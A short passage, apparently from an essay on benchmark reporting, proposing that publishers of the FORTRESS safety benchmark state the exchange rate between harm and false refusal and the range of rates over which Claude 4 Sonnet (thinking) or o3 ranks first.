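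Publishers can fix much of this by stating their exchange rate and the range of rates over which the same model comes first. For FORTRESS, they could report that Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) comes first at a rate of 1, and at any rate from 0.50 to 1.06, while o3 comes first from 1.06 to 4.48. A buyer who thinks a point of harm is as bad as two or three points of false refusal could then choose o3 without settling on an exact rate.
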